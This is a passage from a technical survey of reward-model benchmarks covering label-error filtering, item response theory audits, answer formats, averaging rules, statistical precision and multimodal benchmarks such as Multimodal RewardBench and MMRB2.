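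The researchers checked whether the filter measured more than the small models' own weaknesses. They sorted pairs into easy, medium and hard by the small models' results, then tested other models on each group. The other models also did worse on the harder groups. This supports the method, although all the models come from the same generation and may share weaknesses.

The filter models still seem to be at a disadvantage. On planning, they have the three lowest scores of the 12 models tested (31.8%, 45.3% and 45.7%). On perception, however, one of them beat several larger or newer models, so the effect is less consistent than in VL-RewardBench. Some scores fall below chance for reasons other than filtering. On 100 pairs about pop-ups designed to trick a web agent, GPT-4o scored 17.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15.0%. Neither was a filter model, so the pop-ups probably misled them too.

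This filter hardly changed the coverage, because it chose among ten pairs for the same prompt instead of choosing among prompts.

| Area | Share of the 1,682 starting prompts | Share of the 1,136 final pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 28.7% | 26.3% |
| Planning | 54.3% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 17.0% | 16.0% |

Designers can raise difficulty without giving up coverage if they collect several pairs of answers per prompt and filter within each prompt, or at least within each domain. This requires a larger pool of answers, which is easy to produce when models write them.

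### How filtering concentrates label errors

Let e be the share of pairs in the pool whose label is wrong, and p the probability that a judge recognizes the better answer. The judge disagrees with the label either because the label is wrong and the judge is right, with probability ep, or because the label is right and the judge is wrong, with probability (1 − e)(1 − p). Among the pairs on which they disagree, the share with a wrong label is

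share = ep / ( ep + (1 − e)(1 − p) )

In a pool of 1,000 pairs with a 5% error rate, 50 labels are wrong. A judge that is right 90% of the time disagrees with 45 of those labels and with 95 of the 950 correct ones. A filter that keeps only the pairs where the judge disagrees with the label keeps 140 pairs, and 32% of them are mislabeled. The table gives the share for other values.

| Wrong labels in the pool | Judge right 70% of the time | 90% | 95% |
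|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 8% | 16% |
| 5% | 11% | 32% | 50% |
| 10% | 21% | 50% | 68% |
| 25% | 44% | 75% | 86% |

With a better judge, a larger share of the selected pairs are mislabeled, because the judge makes fewer real mistakes for the filter to find. Once the judge's error rate equals the labels' error rate, half of the selected pairs are mislabeled. The last row is close to RMB, where people disagreed with about a quarter of GPT-4's labels.

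Small judges look safer by this calculation, but requiring several of them to fail together cancels much of the benefit. If k judges make independent mistakes and all disagree with the label, the odds that the label is wrong are

odds = e/(1 − e) · ( p/(1 − p) )^k

If 5% of the labels in the pool are wrong and four judges are each right 66.5% of the time, as Qwen2-VL-7B was on the random pairs, then 45% of the selected pairs are mislabeled, assuming the judges make mistakes independently. If they always made the same mistakes, they would count as one judge and the share would be 9%. Real judges fall somewhere between the two. For VL-RewardBench, 5% is a reasonable guess, since Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 95.2% of the labels on random pairs. The human check removed 75% of the filtered pairs, but many of those were ambiguous rather than mislabeled.

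Without such a check, the benchmark counts correct judgments as errors wherever its labels are wrong. If 32% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 68%, and a model can score higher only by agreeing with some of the wrong labels. This happens in *HH-RLHF*, Anthropic's collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) looked for suspicious labels by placing a similar, already labeled pair in a model's prompt and measuring how much this changed the probability of the label being checked. A stronger model then reviewed the pairs whose labels conflicted with those of similar pairs, and confirmed 2.2 times as many errors among them as among random pairs. On the confirmed errors in the test set, models trained on human preferences disagreed with the official label 73% to 83% of the time.

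The share of labels that are wrong before filtering varies greatly between datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels at 3.6% in HelpSteer, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP, a dataset of preferences from Reddit. The HH-RLHF and SHP figures are so high that they probably include a lot of ordinary disagreement about taste. This distinction matters little for filtering, because a filter for hard items selects disputed labels as readily as wrong ones.

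The formula assumes that judges and labels err independently. If a model from the same family as the judges wrote the labels, both may prefer the same bad answer. The filter then treats the mislabeled pair as easy and drops it. Fewer errors reach the benchmark than the formula predicts, but the benchmark also loses pairs that would have exposed the shared weakness.

Selecting pairs with close scores carries a similar risk. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which covers long reports that AI agents write after searching the web, keeps only pairs whose reports an AI judge scored within 10 points of each other on a 100-point scale. An error of a few points can reverse the order of such a pair, so three annotators with doctorates ranked each task's reports separately and discussed any differences until they agreed.

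### Ways to secure the labels

Every method of checking labels leaves out some tasks.

| Method | Example | What it tends to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| A program tests the answer | code and mathematics in JudgeBench | writing, advice and most conversation |
| The most common answer among many model attempts counts as right | Math in *RewardBench 2* | tasks without a short final answer, and problems that most models get wrong |
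| Two judges must agree | Factuality in *RewardBench 2* | subtle errors that only one judge notices |
| People must agree | VL-RewardBench | questions beyond their knowledge, and matters of taste |

A checking program gives the same result every time, but it tests only what its author thought of. Majority voting among models takes little effort, but the most common answer to a hard problem may be wrong. Malik and colleagues therefore checked all their math items by hand after the vote.

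Agreement between judges can show that labels don't depend on one model's quirks. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a legal benchmark labeled by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model. When three other models judged the same 2,400 answers, 91.7% of the pairs kept the same better answer and 1.2% reversed. This supports the choice of judge, but models with similar training can make the same mistake.

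Such agreement is also least useful for hard items, where it is most needed. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested judges on 1,248 decisions about whether a source supports a claim. On the cases where the judges disagreed, their ranking changed, and no single model reliably matched the label that people had settled on. Keeping only the cases where judges agree would remove these items from the benchmark, while relying on a single model would give them poor labels.

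Human consensus covers the widest range of tasks, provided the annotators have the knowledge and time. In VL-RewardBench, annotators given careful written guidelines still disagreed on some pairs. Their agreement on a sample of 100 pairs averaged 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, and ranged from 0.56 to 0.90 depending on which two annotators were compared.

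A broad benchmark can combine these methods by using one for each domain, as *RewardBench 2* does. Its scores then differ between domains partly because the labels differ in quality.

### An audit with item response theory

Once many models have taken a benchmark, their answers can reveal which labels are wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied a method from educational testing to seven benchmarks, including RewardBench, *RewardBench 2*, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Item response theory estimates the ability of each test taker and the properties of each question together. Here the test takers are 114 models released between 2023 and 2026, six of them reward models. The probability that model m agrees with the label of item i is

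P = cᵢ + (dᵢ − cᵢ) · σ( aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ) )

where θₘ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the item's difficulty and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. A very weak model agrees with the label with probability cᵢ, and a very strong one with probability dᵢ. The logistic function σ produces a smooth curve between the two.

On a correctly labeled item, agreement rises with ability. On a mislabeled item it should fall, because stronger models see that the other answer is better. After estimating the models' abilities, Land and Bikel fitted every item twice, once with dᵢ set to 1 and once with dᵢ set to 0, and compared how well the two curves matched the answers:

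Δℓᵢ = ℓᵢ(d = 0) − ℓᵢ(d = 1)

Here ℓᵢ is the average log-likelihood, which is higher when a curve fits better. A positive Δℓᵢ flags the item as a likely label error. For example, if the weakest models agree with a label 60% of the time and the strongest models agree 5% of the time, the falling curve fits better and Δℓᵢ is positive.

The method flagged 874 of 19,164 items. GPT-5.4 then classified each label as correct, wrong or subjective, using the reasons that models had given for and against it. It classified 81% of the flagged items as wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding subjective ones, it classified 95% as wrong. These rates cover all seven benchmarks together. The next table shows the flags for the four that test reward models, counting only the items included in the analysis.

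| Benchmark | Items | Flagged | Share | Subset with the highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,126 | 86 | 4% | Chat, 13% |
| *RewardBench 2* | 1,373 | 139 | 10% | Precise instruction following, 21% |
| RM-Bench | 9,102 | 596 | 7% | Chat, hard comparisons, 32% |
| JudgeBench | 241 | 21 | 9% | Knowledge, 14% |

If the 81% held for RewardBench alone, about 70 of its 86 flagged items would be wrong or subjective. Across all the benchmarks, the method catches about 710 bad items and misses about 550 (3% of the unflagged items), so it finds only a little more than half of the bad items.

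Land and Bikel read the most suspicious items themselves and found errors from nearly every method of labeling. In RewardBench, a chosen answer about business etiquette in Japan wrongly states that women are expected to lead meetings. GPT-4 had rated it above a shorter, accurate answer. Another error involves a program that passed its unit tests even though it always rounds an average down instead of to the nearest whole number. The correct answer to a physics question in JudgeBench is 209.1 meters, but the benchmark uses 198.7, an error carried over from the answer key of its source, MMLU-Pro.

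The 32% for RM-Bench comes mainly from its style variants, because some of the short chosen answers in its hard comparisons are useless. In one example, the user asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The chosen answer only restates the request in one sentence, while the rejected answer has a working program. Preferring the program isn't a style bias, but RM-Bench scores it as one.

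All 108 generative models disagreed with the label on 27 items. Land and Bikel inspected these items and judged 22 mislabeled and 5 subjective. A designer who used this panel as a filter and kept only the items that every model got wrong would have built a benchmark with no clearly correct labels.

A flag is only a reason to recheck an item's label. The method assumes that stronger models are more often right, which fails when weak models guess and strong models all choose the same plausible wrong answer. It flagged 6 of 165 items in GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions whose answers two independent experts had confirmed. It also flagged some correctly labeled precise-instruction items in *RewardBench 2*, because strong models preferred a fluent answer that broke the instruction. Automatically deleting flagged items would remove items that expose errors strong models share.

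The audit also needs many models. Again leaving aside subjective items, 98% of the 100 most suspicious items had wrong labels when the full panel was used, but only 71% did with seven models. Designers therefore can't rely on the audit before a benchmark's release unless they test dozens of models. Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models reject the label is simpler and works nearly as well, since 91.5% of the top 200 items had wrong labels. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) offers another statistic, based on whether success on one item rises steadily with success on others, and recommends reviewing the worst items, fixing them, scoring the models again and repeating the process.

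### Effects on rankings

Wrong labels change a ranking only if some models agree with them more than others do. In one clear case that Land and Bikel found, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which scores near the top of *RewardBench 2*, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels, compared with 38% for the other reward models. On *RewardBench 2*, 63 items (4.6% of those analyzed) were suspicious enough for manual review. An advantage of 40 points on these items adds almost two points to overall accuracy, enough to change the order of closely matched models.

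The model may have seen the test items in training, or its developers may have tuned it to the benchmark's patterns. The company has not released the training data for this series, so outsiders can't tell which. The finding also casts some doubt on the 93.5% that a model from the same series scored on RM-Bench's hard comparisons. Nearly a third of the labels on the chat comparisons in that set are suspect, so a careful judge should disagree with many of them.

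Audits of other kinds of benchmark found larger effects. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), removing flagged tasks raised average scores on all five agent benchmarks studied, by about 13 points on one of them. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) reports an audit of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks in which removing badly written questions changed model rankings more than removing questions at random. But the remaining questions may also differ in subject and difficulty, so better writing may not be the only cause.

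Designers can repair faulty items instead of deleting them, which preserves coverage, but repairs need checking too. In the same audit, language models rewrote questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had new flaws.

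## Answer formats, averages and statistical precision

After choosing items and checking labels, benchmark designers must decide how many answers each item contains and how to combine the results into one score. These decisions can change a model's score by 10 points or more, even with the same prompts and answer quality. They also affect whether a gap of a point or two between reward models is meaningful.

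### One right answer among several

A reward model that guesses at random will pick the better of two answers half the time. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* that a single comparison is too little evidence. Their benchmark, RewardMATH, takes problems from MATH500, a standard test, and compares one correct solution with nine incorrect ones. The incorrect solutions come from 14 different models, according to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025). A reward model gets an item right only if it scores the correct solution above all nine others, so the chance level is 10%.

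Kim and colleagues also use a milder measure, the mean reciprocal rank:

MRR = (1/M) · Σ 1/rankᵢ

Here M is the number of items and rankᵢ is the position of the correct solution in item i. A correct solution in second place scores 0.5 instead of 0, and scoring solutions at random would give an average of about 0.29.

Models ranked very differently under the new format. The project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* describes a small model that was among the leaders on RewardBench but did worse on RewardMATH than the model that came last on RewardBench. Most judges outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero because they gave all ten solutions the same rating.

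Malik and colleagues used a smaller version of this format in *RewardBench 2*, with one right answer and three wrong ones per prompt in every domain except Ties. This lowers the chance level from 50% to 25%, which leaves more room between random picking and a perfect score.

The leading models scored 20 or more points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the first RewardBench. The format alone could cause part of this drop, but how much depends on how a reward model makes mistakes. The table below is an illustration, not a measurement. It converts accuracy on pairs, p, into accuracy on items with three equally good rejected answers, under three assumptions:

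- **Independent comparisons.** Winning one comparison says nothing about the other two, so the accuracy is p³.
- **Bell curves.** The scores of chosen and rejected answers follow normal distributions with the same spread. The accuracy is ∫ φ(x − δ) · Φ(x)³ dx, where φ is the standard bell curve, Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x, and δ = √2 · z(p) is the distance between the two averages.
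- **Knowing or guessing.** The model either recognizes the right answer or picks at random.

| Accuracy on pairs | Independent comparisons | Bell curves | Knowing or guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 61% | 70% |
| 90% | 73% | 78% | 85% |
| 95% | 86% | 88% | 93% |

A model with 90% accuracy on pairs would lose between 5 and 17 points when the chosen answer must outscore three others. The 17-point loss assumes that the three comparisons are independent. It is probably too large, because a high score for the chosen answer helps in all three. The leaders on RewardBench scored around 95%, where the format lowers accuracy by only 2 to 9 points, so most of their drop probably comes from harder answers and new domains.

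The same calculation suggests that format explains only part of the results on RewardMATH. *AceMath* (2024) reports accuracy above 95% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, but about 30% or lower for most reward models on RewardMATH. A model with 95% accuracy on pairs should still score 63% to 91% when it has to choose the correct answer over nine wrong ones of the same kind. RewardBench compares a human-written solution with one by GPT-4, while the correct solution in RewardMATH is one that GPT-4 rewrote, so style is less of a clue to which solution is correct.

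Extra wrong answers also create more opportunities for label errors. Suppose 2% of rejected answers are as good as the chosen one. Then 2% of pairs contain a label error, as do about 6% of items with three rejected answers and 17% of items with nine. The risk is smaller in mathematics, where a program can compare the final answers, than in open-ended chat.

Judges often give several answers the same rating, and papers score these ties differently. When a judge rates answers separately, Malik and colleagues give it half a point if the chosen answer shares first place with one other, a third if it shares with two, and a quarter if all four tie. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) counts every tie as an error. *Open Rubric System* (2026) has the judge compare answers in pairs, and the chosen answer must beat all three others to win. If a judge puts the chosen answer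 alone in first place on 60% of items and in a two-way tie on another 20%, it scores 70% under the first rule and 60% under the second. Scores for the same judge in different papers may therefore not be comparable.

### How much an item reveals

Item response theory, which Land and Bikel used to find label errors, can also measure how much an item reveals about a model's ability. If very strong models always get the item right, the chance of a correct answer is

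P = c + (1 − c) · σ( a(θ − b) )

where θ, b and a are again the model's ability, the item's difficulty and how sharply it separates models, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. Land and Bikel set c to 1/2 for pairs and 1/4 for items with four answers when they first estimated the models' abilities. The information in one item is

I = a² · (Q/P) · ( (P − c)/(1 − c) )²

where Q = 1 − P. The last bracket equals the chance that the model knows the answer without guessing. Information from different items adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total.

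For a model that has an even chance of knowing the answer, P is 0.75 on a pair, and the information is (0.25/0.75) · 0.5² = 0.083 in units of a². With four answers, P is 0.625 and the information is (0.375/0.625) · 0.5² = 0.150. The four-answer item gives as much information as 1.8 pairs because a correct answer is less likely to be a lucky guess.

| Chance of knowing the answer | Two answers | Four answers | Ten answers |
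|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.027 | 0.060 | 0.103 |
| 50% | 0.083 | 0.150 | 0.205 |
| 90% | 0.043 | 0.066 | 0.080 |

Four answers have the greatest advantage over two on hard items, but someone has to produce and check every answer. When a model has an even chance of knowing the right answer, a pair is slightly better per answer than a four-answer item (0.042 against 0.038), and a ten-answer item is much worse (0.020). Four answers make sense when good prompts are scarce, as they were for *RewardBench 2*, which used unreleased requests from real users. If prompts are plentiful and checking is expensive, the money would be better spent on more pairs, which would also allow broader coverage.

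An item that is too easy provides little information, even with more wrong answers added. If a model has a 99% chance of knowing the answer, a four-answer item provides information of only 0.007, about a twentieth of what it provides at an even chance. Land and Bikel left out 1,685 of their 20,986 items because every generative model gave the same answer, which was correct in most cases. Many were safety items. Such items can confirm that a model meets a basic standard, but they can't show which of these models is better.

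### Several right answers

The Ties domain of *RewardBench 2*, with prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", tests whether a reward model strongly prefers one right answer to another. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, give the weights in its score:

Ties score = 0.6 · accuracy + 0.4 · margin

For one prompt, accuracy is 1 if every right answer scores above every wrong one. Margin is 1 if the gap between the lowest right answer and the highest wrong answer is larger than the spread among the right answers. Here are three reward models with invented scores:

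| Model | Red | Green | Blue | Brown (wrong) | Spread among right answers | Gap to the wrong answer | Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| B | 9.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C | 9.0 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 6.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

An ordinary benchmark that paired "Red" with "Brown" would count all three models as correct. In training, however, model B would push a policy from "Blue" to "Red" far more strongly than from "Brown" to "Blue". The push toward "Red" would make the policy's answers less varied without making them more correct.

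Real reward models behave like this too. Viswanathan and colleagues used a prompt asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, which has several right answers because the tournament includes doubles. An early Skywork model gave Novak Djokovic a score of −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, got −18.8. The model scored the right answer above the wrong one in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but the one failure would give it a Ties score of 0 on this prompt.

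Viswanathan and colleagues prefer to report the two abilities separately. Discriminative ability is the chance that a better answer scores higher by more than a set tolerance, and specificity is the chance that two equally good answers score within that tolerance. With a tolerance of 3 points, the Skywork model's discriminative ability on the Wimbledon prompt was 83.3% and its specificity was 25%. They also prove that a reward model can rank every better answer above every worse one and still have low specificity. Such a model would get a perfect score on any benchmark made only of pairs in which one answer is clearly better.

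To address this, they run the reward model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, use the variation to estimate how uncertain each score is, and give answers with similar scores the same value. On the Ties prompts, this raised the average of the two measures for several popular reward models but modestly reduced their discriminative ability. Ties therefore extends what a benchmark covers by testing a property of the scores that harder pairs would not have tested.

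### Averaging by domain or by item

Malik and colleagues calculate a score for each of the six domains and average them equally. The alternative is to count every item equally, which gives large domains more weight:

| Domain | Items | Weight when averaging by domain | Weight when averaging by item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 16.7% | 25.5% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 16.7% | 8.6% |
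| Math | 183 | 16.7% | 9.8% |
| Safety | 450 | 16.7% | 24.1% |
| Focus | 495 | 16.7% | 26.5% |
| Ties | 102 | 16.7% | 5.5% |

Focus and Safety are the two easiest domains for most leading models, and together they contain half the items. Averaging by item rather than by domain therefore raises most scores, favors models that do well on these two domains, and gives less weight to precise instructions, mathematics and ties.

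Whether scores are averaged by domain or by item can reverse a ranking. In Malik and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 79.5% by domain and QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar model, averages 76.7%. By item, Gemini averages 80.4% and the scalar model averages 83.0%. Gemini is much better at mathematics and precise instructions, while the scalar model is better at Focus and Safety.

Papers don't all average scores the same way. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) reports an overall score of 75.55% for Qwen3-32B on *RewardBench 2*, which matches an average by item. The domain average of the same results is 70.9%, so comparing the published figure with the official leaderboard, which averages by domain, would overstate the model's relative performance by almost five points. Adding written criteria to the judge's prompt raised the item average by 6.7 points and the domain average by 8.5. The domain average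 rose more because the largest gain was in Ties, the smallest domain.

Weighting domains equally also makes it easy to lower a benchmark's scores. If designers added a seventh domain of 100 items on which the leading Skywork model scored 30%, the model's domain average would fall from 84.1% to 76.4%, while its average by item would fall only from 88.7% to 85.7%. The benchmark would look much harder although the other 1,865 items were unchanged.

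Neither rule reflects how often each kind of request occurs in use. If the benchmark's makers publish the domain scores, a developer who knows the mix of requests can weight the scores to match.

### Standard errors and close ranks

A score also depends on which items happened to enter the benchmark. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends treating the items as a sample and publishing a standard error, the typical size of the resulting error. For an accuracy p on n independent items, it is

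SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A model that gets 40% of the 160 precise-instruction items right has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 160) = 0.039, or 3.9 points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 32% to 48%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 2,400 items.

For the average of six domains, the formula is

SE = (1/6) · √( Σ p_d(1 − p_d) / n_d )

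where p_d and n_d are the accuracy and number of items in domain d. Treating the Ties score as an ordinary accuracy, this comes to about 1.1 points for the leading Skywork model. Precise instructions, mathematics and ties account for about 91% of the variance (the standard error squared), though they contain only 445 of the 1,865 items. Averaging by item would reduce the standard error to 0.7 points. Giving small, hard domains equal weight therefore makes the total less precise, and the cheapest way to improve precision is to add items to those domains.

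The difference between two models' scores has a larger standard error than either score. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 points, and a gap would have to exceed 3 points to be significant at the 5% level. The top two models in Malik and colleagues' table are 2.0 points apart. The models in places 8 to 15 all score between 75.3% and 76.7%, so their order could easily be due to chance.

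Because all models take the same test, a paired comparison can detect smaller gaps. It ignores the items that both models get right or both get wrong:

SE of the difference = √( ( u + v − (u − v)² ) / n )

Let u be the share of items that only the first model gets right, and v the share that only the second gets right. Suppose two models score 80% and 77% on 500 items. If their results are treated as separate samples, the 3-point difference has a standard error of 2.6 points and is not significant. If u is 5% and v is 2%, the paired standard error is 1.2 points, and the difference is significant. If u is 13% and v is 10%, the paired standard error is 2.1 points, and the difference is not significant. Pairing helps most when the two models make mostly the same mistakes.

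*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the error in a comparison depends on which two models are compared, so one error bar per model on a leaderboard is not enough. A paired comparison needs each model's result on every item. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page has these results for 188 models or judges on 1,824 *RewardBench 2* items, so researchers can compare many of these models without running them again. For averages over several domains, they can use a paired bootstrap, which redraws the items at random thousands of times and counts how often one model beats the other.

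The same judge may give different verdicts on the same answers, which adds another source of error. Averaging several runs reduces this error. In a worked example with 164 coding problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* finds that averaging lowers the smallest detectable difference between typical models from 8 points to between 2 and 4. A scalar reward model normally returns the same score every time, so repeating the test doesn't make the result more precise.

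Items that share material provide less information than the same number of independent items. RM-Bench makes nine comparisons from the same six answers to each prompt. For a model with 70% accuracy, treating all 11,943 comparisons as independent gives a standard error of 0.4 points. If the nine results for a prompt always agreed, there would effectively be 1,327 items and the standard error would be 1.3 points. The true standard error lies between the two. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes standard errors that account for groups of related items. None of these calculations accounts for label errors, which do not shrink when a benchmark measures agreement with its labels more precisely.

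### Benchmarks as distributions over difficulty

An average also depends on how many easy and hard items a benchmark contains. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, give each item a difficulty z between 0 and 1, estimated with item response theory. They write a model's score as

S = (1/n) · Σ s(zᵢ)

where s(z) is the model's expected accuracy on items of difficulty z. If two models are equally good on easy items and 20 points apart on hard ones, a benchmark with 80% easy items shows a gap of 4 points, and one with 50% easy items shows a gap of 10.

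Sun and colleagues propose two diagnostics. The Wasserstein distance, W, is the average distance that items would have to move along the difficulty scale to match a target distribution. For four items at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and an even target of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, it is (0.025 + 0.175 + 0.325 + 0.475) / 4 = 0.25. They prove that

| gap on the benchmark − gap under the target | ≤ L · W

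where L is the fastest rate at which one model's lead over the other changes with difficulty. MATH500 has a distance of 0.164 from an even spread. If a lead changes by at most 5 points for each step of 0.1 in difficulty, L is 0.5 and the benchmark can distort the lead by at most 8.2 points. A true lead of 10 points could shrink but not reverse.

The other diagnostic is the largest gap between neighboring items, counting the ends of the scale as items. In the example with four items, this gap runs from 0.4 to 1. A model that improved only on items in that range would get the same score as before. Sun and colleagues prove that when an improvement covers a range no wider than the largest gap, even unlimited repeated runs may fail to detect it.

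They examined 25 benchmarks, none of them for reward models. Ten were at least 0.10 away from an even spread, and eight had a gap of at least 0.10. Small benchmarks tend to have larger gaps, but HumanEval, with 164 programming problems, had a gap of 0.165. They also had a language model rewrite existing items to fit the gaps. Adding three of these items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

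Sun and colleagues treat an even spread of difficulty as a neutral default, not as the best target for every purpose. A sample of everyday comparisons may contain too few hard items, so designers of reward model benchmarks can include items at every level of difficulty and then weight the results to match how the model is used.

A single difficulty scale can also hide poor coverage. In *RewardBench 2*, most Focus items are easy for current models and most precise-instruction items are hard. The combined items might spread evenly from easy to hard even though neither domain does, and the benchmark would not measure progress on hard Focus items. Designers should therefore calculate the largest difficulty gap within each domain. They should check the labels first, because a mislabeled item that strong models "fail" can look extremely difficult, which stretches the scale and creates a false gap.

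### Correlations between benchmarks

A new benchmark adds little to the ranking of reward models if older benchmarks already put the models in the same order. Malik and colleagues trained 17 reward models and tested them on five benchmarks, counting the two parts of PPE separately. The correlations between the benchmarks were all between 0.89 and 0.98, which suggests that harder or broader tests hardly change the ranking.

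But three of the 17 models were deliberately poor, and one of them scored only 6.1% on *RewardBench 2*. Any reasonable benchmark ranks such models last, which raises every correlation. The second column below leaves them out, using the scores Malik and colleagues published.

| Correlation with *RewardBench 2* | All 17 models | Without the three poor models |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.97 | 0.90 |
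| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human preference | 0.89 | 0.46 |

The agreement on human preference drops the most. With 14 models, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.46 runs from about −0.1 to 0.8, so the true value is very uncertain. The models also differ by only 4 points on the human preference part of PPE, and small random errors lower a correlation when scores are so close. Still, the high correlations mostly show that the benchmarks separate good reward models from bad ones, which is much easier than ranking the good ones.

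The 17 models are also closely related, since they share a few base models and two collections of training data. Agreement between the two versions of RewardBench was weaker for outside models, and benchmark results can differ even more when the models are of different types. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the scalar model INF-ORM beats GPT-4o by 8.4 points on RewardBench, but GPT-4o leads by 3.5 points on PPE's human preferences. A developer choosing between a scalar model and a judge would learn more from a broader set of tests than from a more precise version of either benchmark.

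Harder items don't always change the ranking of reward models. While building the Factuality domain, Malik and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the wrong answers. Reward models had the most trouble with answers containing mistakes that models had made unprompted, but scores on the different versions still correlated above 0.85. Making a domain harder mainly leaves room for future models to improve, whereas adding a new domain can reveal a weakness that the existing items do not test.

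## Benchmarks for images, video and mixed media

Reward models increasingly have to judge images, video and audio as well as text, which makes both coverage and labeling harder. With text and images, the prompt and the answer can each contain either or both, which gives nine combinations. Adding video, audio and 3D objects allows 31 mixtures on each side, or 961 combinations. Most have no practical use, but the useful ones range from describing a photo to making a video from a script.

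Automatic checks are also scarce, since no program reliably decides which of two pictures fits a request better. CLIPScore is a common automatic measure of how closely a picture matches a text. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2026) found that it gave the higher score to the picture people preferred in only 51.0% of pairs, barely better than chance.

Answers to the same prompt can also differ in medium. One answer may explain a geometry problem in words, and another may add a diagram. A judge may then prefer the answer with the diagram even if the diagram is wrong.

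### Multimodal RewardBench

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) covers only prompts that contain text and an image, with answers in text. It has 5,211 pairs in six domains, two of which are split into parts in the table below. The last column shows the best of the eight judges tested at release.

| Domain | Pairs | Source of the label | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
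| General correctness | 623 | human experts | 63.5% |
| General preference | 654 | human experts | 69.0% |
| Knowledge | 630 | answer key, then human experts | 73.9% |
| Reasoning: mathematics | 514 | answer key, then human experts | 68.9% |
| Reasoning: code | 582 | known correct and faulty code | 65.1% |
| Safety: bias | 508 | fixed rule | 94.5% |
| Safety: toxicity | 500 | existing labels | 60.6% |
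| Visual questions | 1,200 | answer key | 87.2% |

For knowledge and mathematics, each pair contains a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, as in JudgeBench. Experts paid $250 an hour then read the reasoning behind the correct answers and rejected about 40% of them for flawed reasoning, which an answer key alone would have missed.

Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with 72.0%, but without the two safety sets, Claude leads by about 73% to 71%. The bias prompts in the safety sets show a person and ask, for example, whether the person is rich or poor. The right answer is always "unclear", so a reward model that had learned to prefer that word would get every pair right. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) therefore leaves these pairs out.

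The public version also differs from the one Yasunaga and colleagues tested. It has only 4,711 pairs because a restrictive license kept the toxicity pairs out. The toxicity pairs were among the hardest, and both leading models score about 73% without them. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) therefore recalculates the older scores before comparing them with new ones.

Other differences are harder to correct for. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) reports 64.6% for GPT-5, well below the 71.5% that Yasunaga and colleagues measured for the older GPT-4o. GPT-5 is unlikely to be the worse judge, so the two tests probably used different instructions or a different selection of pairs.

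### Building MMRB2

Multimodal RewardBench 2, or MMRB2, first appeared in December 2025 and extends the test to answers that contain images. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks:

- **Text to image:** making a picture from a description.
- **Image editing:** changing or combining one to three pictures according to an instruction.
- **Interleaved generation:** writing text with pictures in between, as in an illustrated story or a how-to guide.
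- **Multimodal reasoning:** solving a problem about images, sometimes by drawing or cropping pictures along the way.

Hu and colleagues took prompts from 21 sources, including new sets for tasks that older benchmarks lacked, such as editing several images together. The answers come from 23 models and agents. The researchers added the agents, which are language models that can call image tools, because even strong image models often failed at interleaved generation and reasoning.

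For the first three tasks, nine judges compared the answers in both orders, giving 18 votes per pair. The judges were GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, two Gemini 2.5 models, three Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers removed a pair if at least 90% of the votes (17 or more) went to the same answer.

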